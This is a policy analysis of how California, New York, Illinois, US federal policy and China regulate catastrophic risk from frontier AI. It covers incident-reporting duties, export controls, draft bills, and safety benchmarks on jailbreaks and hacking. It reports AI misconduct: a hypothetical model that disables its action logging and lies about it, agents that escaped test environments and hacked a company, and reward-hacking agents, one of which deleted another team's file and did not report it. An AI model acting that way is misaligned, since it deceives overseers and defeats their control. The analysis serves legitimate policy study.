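Suppose a developer with $5 billion in revenue has trained a model above the threshold. Only its own engineers use the model, and they work in offices in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 7 December 2026, staff discover that the model has switched off the logging of its actions and lied about it. They conclude that this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, though nobody has been hurt.

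Only California's law is in force. The company must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services by 22 December. The report must include when the incident happened, why it qualifies, a short description, and a note that it involved internal use. The company must also follow the incident procedure in its own framework, because ignoring it would be a separate violation.

If staff made the same discovery at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027, the company would have to report it to New York's office, the Illinois emergency agency and the Illinois attorney general by 9 a.m. on Thursday 14 January, and to California by 26 January. If lives were in immediate danger, all three laws would also require the company to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours.

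None of these laws would automatically make the company stop using the model. Whether it had to stop would depend on what it had promised in its framework. The company is also the first to judge whether the risk has risen "materially", and it would file nothing if it decided the risk had not.

### Whether publishing a policy is enough

Companies can comply with these laws by writing a policy and keeping to it. A developer with a lenient framework is therefore legally safer than one that commits to demanding tests and misses one, which gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 53 would not by itself have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause development.

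Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that California would have to rely on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. This criticism seems fair because, although the Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, SB 53 gives no agency the job of inspecting developers or repeating their tests.

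Supporters can answer that a published promise is worth more when a company can be sued for breaking it. Several companies that pledged in Seoul to publish a safety framework never did, but California now requires large frontier developers to publish one. Hochul called New York's law "a strong and sensible standard", according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*.

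The laws also leave room for stricter rules. California's legislators wrote into SB 53 that smaller developers may one day pose a catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed". From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on whether to change the models and companies the law covers.

Illinois required audits less than a year after California left them out, which supports the view that these laws are a foundation for stricter ones. But New York removed its ban on risky releases in the same period. CSIS finds that the most demanding proposals have failed, while bills that match leading companies' existing practices have passed. States therefore seem more likely to add reporting requirements than to set a legal limit on how dangerous a model may be.

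### A lawsuit over escaped agents

California has already opened a formal investigation into a frontier safety incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the investigation in August 2026. He served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

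California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November. The suit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, 2026). The state calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

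Public nuisance is a centuries-old claim against conduct that endangers a community, and it applies regardless of how much computing power was used to train a model. The accusation that OpenAI misled the public overlaps with SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But if a model escapes from a test environment without injuring anyone, SB 53 requires the developer to report it only if the escape meets the law's narrow test for deception. One of the year's most prominent failures of control may therefore not have qualified as a "critical safety incident" under the law.

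Outsiders cannot easily judge how well companies have otherwise complied, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must give legislators an anonymised summary each year.

### A small share of state AI law

Catastrophic risk is a minor subject in state AI legislation. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that 38 states adopted in 2025. Only two of these, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, were aimed at catastrophes from frontier models. Illinois added a third in 2026. Most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

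Far more states have passed laws on deepfakes than on frontier models. By 2025, 28 states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns, though constitutional protection for speech limits how far such laws can go. Many states also ban sexual deepfakes made without consent. California's AB 2602 protects performers from contracts that give away too much control over digital copies of them. The University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* lists AB 2602 alongside California's rules applying anti-discrimination law to AI in employment.

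In May 2024, Colorado passed a broader law against discrimination by AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A year later, its legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026. The EU likewise delayed its rules on hiring software but kept its rules on frontier models on schedule. About 20 states have general privacy laws that also apply to personal data in AI systems, but most were not written with AI in mind.

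Children and companion chatbots are a newer concern. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed two weeks after SB 53, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind the user at least every three hours that it is not human and that they should take a break. Operators must also take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, whereas only the attorney general can enforce the main duties in SB 53.

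Some legislators have tried to cover both kinds of danger at once. An Illinois General Assembly bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to publish a single plan for public safety and child protection. The law that Illinois passed covers only catastrophic risk.

### What the state laws require

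The three frontier laws are unusually specific about which harms they cover: weapons, autonomous crime and loss of control. They leave censorship and discrimination to other laws. Most state AI law, however, consists of rules on harm to individuals and controls on content.

The state laws on frontier models are binding, though those in New York and Illinois have not yet taken effect. President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress.

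In California, a large developer must use its own framework to assess a model before release, and must report incidents afterwards. Unlike the provider of a Chinese chatbot, it does not need approval or have to reach a fixed score.

Each state's attorney general enforces its law, and an emergency or financial agency helps by receiving the reports. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has shown he is willing to sue a leading developer, but no court has ruled on the case yet.

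## US federal policy: testing and emergency powers without a general statute

No federal statute requires an AI developer to test a frontier model, plan for a catastrophe or report a near miss. Presidents and agencies have filled part of the gap with executive orders, voluntary agreements and an export control. The export control lasted 18 days in June 2026 and led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models worldwide. Because Congress wrote none of these policies, a president can reverse them quickly, as one did with the first policy.

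### The reporting duty of 2023

The United States had a binding federal rule on frontier models for about fifteen months. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence, he told the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. Developers had to describe the training, say who owned the model's weights, explain how they protected those weights, and hand over the results of tests for dangerous abilities.

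The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Even a small, specialised model might help design a pathogen. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters. But developers did not have to pass any test or get permission before releasing a model.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term (Mondaq, 2026). Three days later he issued a replacement, which aims to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (text reproduced by CounselStack). State laws, including SB 53 and the RAISE Act, still use the 10^26 threshold.

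### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration had also set up an AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the Safety Institute test their models before release. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented the change as a break with regulation.

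CAISI continued its testing and, on 5 May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide. Some of the work can take place on classified systems, which matters for nuclear weapons because evaluators could not discuss a good test in public.

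CAISI's tests are probably closer to what a catastrophic-risk rule needs than anything in China's filing system. But companies sign up for them voluntarily, by contract, and CAISI cannot block the release of a model that does badly.

### Washington against the state laws

The administration has spent more effort on stopping states from regulating AI than on regulating it. Its allies in Congress first tried to attach a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the 2025 budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. He also wanted to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

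An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The government has to persuade a court that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with a federal statute, and few federal statutes cover AI. The Justice Department has since joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). This part of the campaign has therefore targeted a rule on individual harm rather than any of the three state laws on frontier models.

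### The content law that Congress passed

Congress did agree on one AI-related law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025 after near-unanimous votes. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether they are real photographs or "digital forgeries", including those made with AI. Offenders face up to two years in prison if the victim is an adult and up to three if the victim is a minor. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and the law exempts images that are a matter of public concern.

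The second part binds platforms that host users' posts. Since 19 May 2026 they have had to offer a way to request removal, take an image down within 48 hours of a valid request from a victim, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer protection agency, can penalise platforms that fail to do so. Civil liberties groups object that platforms facing this deadline will often delete material before checking the complaint, which would let people use false complaints to remove lawful material.

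The Act regulates publishing. It places no duties, such as testing or reporting, on a developer whose image generator produces such images on request. A companion bill, the DEFIANCE Act, would let victims sue those who make or spread the images. It passed the Senate on 13 January 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

As with the EU's new ban on sexual images, few companies will defend the conduct in public.

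### A voluntary framework for dangerous models

Federal policy on frontier models changed in spring 2026, after Anthropic decided its Mythos model was too good at hacking for general release. The company gave the model only to selected organisations, which used it to find flaws in their own software. Anthropic says it then worked with the government for about ten weeks on what became the executive order of 2 June.

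The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency can designate a model above a set threshold on the benchmark as a "covered frontier model". Developers who joined the framework would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners". The government would also help choose those partners, so that organizations such as banks or power companies could repair their systems before attackers got a similar tool.

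Trump ruled out making this compulsory. Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The benchmark covers only hacking, so a model that could guide someone through making a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would not qualify as a covered frontier model, although CAISI might still test it under its own agreements.

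Officials finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026), and briefed more than ten companies at the White House the next day. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret on 10 September.

People at the meeting said that the framework covers only closed models, and that Trump's advisers told the companies they would not ask for tests of open-weight models for now, according to 高 (2026) in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report for Yicai. Leaving out open-weight models is odd on safety grounds, since developers cannot recall them once they are released.

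### Eighteen days of export control

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the government showed that it did not have to rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. The two products use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to two of its models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

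The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but the claim is specific enough for rivals and officials to check.

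Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before Congress. According to S&P Global, he was asked about a reported call from Amazon's chief executive and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He said CAISI is the part of the department that makes such assessments. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested its old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless officials worried mainly about the underlying model.

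The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. As Lawfare explains, such a letter takes effect at once and spares the department the public consultation that a general rule requires. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

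- Section 4817(b)(1) of the export control statute, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which allows a licence requirement where an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither fits well. The second concerns particular countries, yet the order also covered people such as a Canadian paralegal or a French engineer in San Francisco. More fundamentally, someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model itself. Mayer Brown points to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. Congress is also considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bureau does not already have it.

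Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the government's best argument, which is that access may gradually give away the technology through distillation. A rival can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own on the answers. But under the existing regulations, showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that a computer runs is not an export, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The essay calls the legal backing "novel and uncertain".

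The administration had weakened its own position a year earlier, in May 2025, when it dropped a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have put the weights of advanced models on the export control list. The rule would have made the model a listed item, though it would not have settled whether using a model counts as exporting it.

A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Three days later Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to "certain trusted partners", in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, computing power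 for tests, and quick warnings about serious bypasses.

OpenAI faced milder government pressure. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, and it released the model broadly on 9 July after more testing. A White House official insisted that "no such permission is required or granted" (Hogue-Spears, 2026, *China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*). But the government had just forced a competitor's models off the market, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to the request.

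### The bills

Members of Congress have proposed replacing this improvisation with a statute. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. They introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. In September, Reuters reported the outline of a Senate draft by Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

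| | Great American AI Act (draft, June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft (as reported in September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Frontier developers, sorted into tiers | Developers of the most advanced models |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework | Publish transparency reports and undergo audits | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks |
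| Outside checks | Audits | Independent verification organisations | In dispute |
| State laws | Overrides laws on AI development for three years | Overrides the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois | Overrides state AI laws |

The June draft would have turned the state laws into a national one. It defines catastrophic risk by the familiar thresholds of 50 people harmed or $1 billion in damage, and a framework would have to cover stolen weights and internally used models that evade oversight. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports much larger fines, of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. States could also keep regulating how people use AI, so a law on hiring software or companion chatbots would probably survive, but California's requirement to publish summaries of training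 data would not.

Under the FRONTIER Act, each higher tier of developer takes on all the duties of the tiers below. The bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) defines "AI-related development expenditures", which suggests that spending helps determine who is covered. Each violation could cost $1 million per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026). The bill omits the June draft's whistleblower protections but sets up a confidential channel for employees to report incidents.

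The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to stop a developer if there were an imminent catastrophic risk. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the Senate draft would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The senators had not published a text, and they had not settled how far this power would reach or who would run the tests. If they kept the power to block, the United States would have a stronger check before release than the EU, where a developer can launch without waiting for approval.

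Overriding state law is the hardest part to win support for. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. OpenAI wants federal rules to replace the states' laws, while Anthropic opposes that unless the federal rules are at least as strong. Supporters of a single standard have a fair point about frontier models, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and gains little from filling out three sets of incident forms. The risk is that Congress overrides the state laws and then fails to renew or enforce its own.

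None of the three had become law by early December 2026, a month after the midterm elections. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that no bill had enough support to advance, and Thune was unsure that the Senate draft would get "any traction". Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

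### The case against binding rules

The administration argues mainly from competition. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that AI companies "can self-police" and that the country would lose its edge over China if it imposed a moratorium on development. The argument is somewhat persuasive when the lead is small. Hogue-Spears notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, already scores near the top on coding tasks, so American developers might fall behind if they delay for long.

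These bills would mainly require testing, planning and reporting, not a moratorium, and the largest developers already do much of this under California's law. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wants strong federal standards with independent testing and opposes overriding the states for anything weaker.

The second argument concerns harm to innovation. The June order opens by saying that the administration will not stifle AI with "overly burdensome regulation". Ten days later, the administration caused businesses that relied on Fable 5 to lose it within hours, which was probably the most expensive regulatory event in the industry's history. A testing requirement known in advance would have delayed Anthropic by some weeks, at no cost to its customers. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process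 that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Trump's third argument is that the government needs no new powers. In September he dismissed fears of AI catastrophe as a "hoax" and wrote that "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The response in June gives this argument some support. Commerce acted three days after a release, while the EU's AI Office, despite having a detailed statute behind it, took weeks to send its first formal questions about models that had escaped in July. Classified benchmarks can also change as models improve, whereas a compute threshold in a statute may be out of date within a year or two. But existing powers offer little assurance under a president who calls the danger a hoax, because their use depends on who holds them and whether that person believes in the danger.

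### Security powers and catastrophic risk

Whether the June directive counts as regulating catastrophic risk depends on whether one judges it by its effect or its terms. Judged by its effect, it was the most forceful step any of the three governments has taken against a frontier model. Officials feared that people would use the model for serious cyberattacks, a form of catastrophic misuse, and they got it off the market, which no Chinese or European regulator has done with a frontier model.

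The order restricted access by users' nationality, so an American criminal could in principle have kept using Fable 5 while a Danish hospital lost it. This was not apparent in practice because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone. China's draft export list also controls who receives a model and leaves domestic use alone. The US order set no standard either, so other developers could not tell which abilities, or how weak a safeguard, would bring a similar order.

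This is better described as a power over catastrophic risk than as a rule about it. It mostly takes effect once officials are already alarmed, whereas a rule would set out developers' obligations beforehand. The power still influences behaviour in advance. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calls the White House approach a "soft compliance system", in which a company has no real room to refuse once officials see a national security risk. Five Democratic senators objected in a letter that companies needed clear rules, not shifting directives.

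Security powers such as export controls deal with the risk of a model reaching the wrong people. They are poorly suited to a model that escapes its developer's control inside an American data centre, where no foreigner is involved and nothing has been exported.

### What federal policy requires

Federal documents name cyberattacks more clearly than any other AI risk. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly, and the draft bills add loss of control. But Congress has legislated directly against only one AI-related harm, the publication of intimate images.

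The TAKE IT DOWN Act is binding. The export directive was also binding while it lasted, but only on one company. The June order binds federal agencies but leaves developers free to refuse.

A developer that finishes a frontier model this month therefore has no federal duty to test it before release or to report an accident afterwards. It would be unwise to release a model with strong hacking abilities without contacting CAISI first, but officials would decide the consequences at the time.

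Enforcement is split in the same way. The Federal Trade Commission and prosecutors can enforce a statute on intimate images. The national cyber director and the treasury and commerce secretaries share the lead on frontier models, and as of August the White House had not put any one of them in charge.

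## Do content rules also make models safer against severe misuse?

China does not legally require developers to test whether a model can help build a weapon, but its content rules could still make such help harder to get. A company that must keep its chatbot from inciting subversion has to learn how to control what the chatbot writes. It could then use the same methods against requests for nerve agents or malware. If this effect is large, a comparison of laws understates the protection that China's rules provide.

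### How the spillover would work

To get a chatbot through filing, a Chinese company filters the training data, trains the model to refuse certain requests and tests its answers. It could extend all three steps to cover weapons. Software that removes banned political material could also remove instructions for growing dangerous pathogens in the same pass. Models learn to refuse from examples, so engineers can cover a new subject by adding examples. Staff who maintain thousands of test questions can write some about toxins.

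The argument is most convincing for small companies. A start-up might have nobody working on safety if it had no regulator to satisfy, but in China it needs people who can assess a model before the public uses it.

These methods only help if the company knows what to look for. Judging whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen takes a biologist, and none of the standard's 31 listed risks requires a company to hire one. Someone who wants a weapon also has a stronger reason to keep trying after a refusal than most people who ask about a banned political subject, who are probably curious and will give up.

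Hacking is even harder to control through content rules. A request to find a flaw in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or a thief, and it need not contain any forbidden words. Loss of control may not involve a harmful request. An agent can cheat on a task or switch off its own logs without writing anything a censor would object to.

If content rules also make models safer against severe misuse, Chinese models should compare best with their rivals on ordinary harmful content, less well on chemical and biological weapons, and worse still on hacking. They should have no advantage on loss of control.

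### What developers test and publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six categories. Seven outside experts assigned the grades using public documents, benchmark results and a survey of the companies, all dated up to 3 June. The categories most relevant to the spillover argument are "current harms", which combines scores on general safety benchmarks with privacy, watermarking, past incidents and military use, and "risk assessment", which covers tests for dangerous abilities and whether outsiders check them.

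| Developer | Home | Published safety framework | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Yes | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | US | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | US/UK | Yes | C | C+ |
| Meta | US | Yes | D- | D+ |
| xAI | US | Yes | F | D- |
| Z.ai | China | No | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | No | C- | F |
| DeepSeek | China | No | D- | F |
| Mistral | France | No | F | F |

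Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, and Alibaba did better than Meta, xAI and Mistral on current harms, but all three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment. This is consistent with content rules having a modest spillover that doesn't extend beyond everyday content. The Future of Life Institute writes that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership".

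Chinese companies score better on current harms partly because of scandals elsewhere. Reviewers marked xAI down over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of minors, and Meta over its record on children's safety. Foreign reviewers may also hear less about incidents in China.

The five developers with published frameworks are all American-owned. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, came last overall, although it has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It may have sent the AI Office an unpublished framework. Still, the EU's frontier rules, which are the broadest, have not made Mistral the most open about its safety work.

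Publishing a framework does not guarantee much either. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group, and xAI has no procedure linking bad test results to release decisions. None of the nine companies had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. That is a serious gap, because the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work in chemistry and biology.

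The number of companies with published frameworks nonetheless more than doubled within the year, reaching at least 12 by November 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

Such scorecards partly measure how willing a company is to answer questions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. They finished in the last four places. Axios also notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, so its panel may give more weight to written plans for extreme scenarios than a Chinese regulator would. To reduce bias, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation with each category.

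### Tests of hacking

Some of the most useful evidence on Chinese models comes from CAICT, a state think tank under China's industry ministry. It tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai and published the results in November 2025. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and that 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers asked the models to rewrite code for malicious purposes, the models resisted 53.7% of the time. CAICT rated two models high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable".

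By then China's rules on generative AI had been in force for over two years, but they had evidently not led these companies to give their coding models strong defences against misuse for hacking. CAICT's report also suggests why, observing that foreign safety tests tend to emphasise frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values.

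Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. *AI Under Heaven*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the British testers found DeepSeek's refusals of hacking tasks flimsy. They also found that two open-weight models trailed closed ones in offensive hacking by only a few months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four months behind and DeepSeek V4-Pro five. In 2025, UK AISI had put the gap at six to ten months.

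Later that month the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 tasks built on real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It also covers a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours.

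| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the browser tasks | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| Browser tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder.

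Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The two institutes had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure those models' full abilities, so the study compares hacking skill across countries, not willingness to refuse. It shows that Kimi's safeguards were inadequate against hacking, but not whether the American safeguards would have stopped the American models.

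CAICT, UK AISI and CAISI all found weak protection against hacking in Chinese models. Bias is unlikely to explain the finding, because the three have different interests. CAICT's parent ministry promotes Chinese industry, while CAISI belongs to the department that runs American export controls.

### Different safeguards under one law

Safeguards also vary widely among American developers. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tested four American models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under 300 dollars.

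All four developers operate under the same federal policy, and California's SB 53 was already in force. That law sets no minimum strength for safeguards, so all four could be complying with it. If developers in one country can differ this much, a gap between a Chinese and an American model may reflect the two companies more than the two legal systems.

The security start-up Gray Swan measures chemical and biological safeguards more broadly, on 54 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards:

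| Model | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Low success rates can still add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, a 2.9% chance per attempt would become about a 25% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, since 1 − 0.971^10 ≈ 0.25.

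Gray Swan also ran a public contest in November 2026 in which people tried to break 24 models. They succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, in 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from the American company Nvidia, in 11.4% of attempts.

### Cheating and loss of control

Content rules should help least with models that misbehave without prompting from the user. Gray Swan tests for one form of this, called reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by cheating. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

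GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models tested, in 0.8% of runs, and the seven best performers were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, but that two closed American models, Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated even more often, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs respectively.

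Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs, so one Google model cheats nearly eight times as often as another under the same laws. How a developer trains a particular model seems to matter far more here than where the developer is based. Cheating on office tasks is far less serious than escaping human control, but it does show whether an agent will ignore its user's intentions to reach a goal.

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks hacking, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. It gives each model a Risk Index that rises with the model's dangerous abilities and falls as its safeguards improve. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, which covers the platform's first results from late 2025, reported that the highest index of any model had risen over the previous year by 31% for hacking, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss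 of control.

In the first results, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed at low risk in all four areas, while the risk from DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen) and MiniMax models rose early and then fell. China's requirements for chatbots hardly changed during that year, so they cannot easily explain both the rise and the fall.

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that in the first quarter of 2026, safeguards against misuse improved but safety against loss of control stagnated. This is roughly what one would expect if developers were getting better at teaching models to refuse requests, since refusals do little to prevent an agent's own misconduct. But the platform behind these findings tracks developers in several countries, and those outside China were improving their models' refusals without having to pass a Chinese filing.

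Concordia AI launched a second version of the platform in July 2026 and reported in August that the risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. The indices can rise as models become more capable, even if safeguards stay the same, and the new version may have included harder tests. The increase is therefore a warning about frontier models in general, but weak evidence on whether Chinese safeguards got better or worse.

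### Weights that anyone can download

Open weights are probably the most important limit on any spillover. A Chinese chatbot gets through filing partly because the service around the model has keyword filters, staff who monitor its use, and the power to suspend users. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of these safeguards. The model keeps the refusals it learned in training, but users can remove those by training it further.

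A Chinese open model used abroad may therefore have much weaker protection than the filed chatbot used in China, even if both have the same weights. Foreign evaluators who test the downloadable version measure the risk to the world fairly, but they may underrate what filing achieves inside China. Several leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so comparing the two countries' models often means comparing open models with closed ones.

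Kimi K3's size offers a little protection against misuse. ASPI points out that the model, at 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for people to run on their own devices. Most people will therefore use it through Moonshot or another hosting company. Moonshot can enforce its rules only on its own service, but an attacker who wants to avoid them has to find a host with looser rules or rent a great deal of hardware.

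### Money and recent changes in China

Chinese developers also have less computing power to spare. ASPI attributes their thin safety testing partly to American export controls on chips, which lead researchers to save what they have for building models. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* agrees that the constraints are real but describes Chinese companies adapting to them. A chip shortage might explain why a company runs fewer tests, but it hardly explains why a company publishes no safety framework, since writing one takes almost no computing power. Money doesn't guarantee good risk assessment either, since xAI has trained some of the largest models in the world and still got a D- for it.

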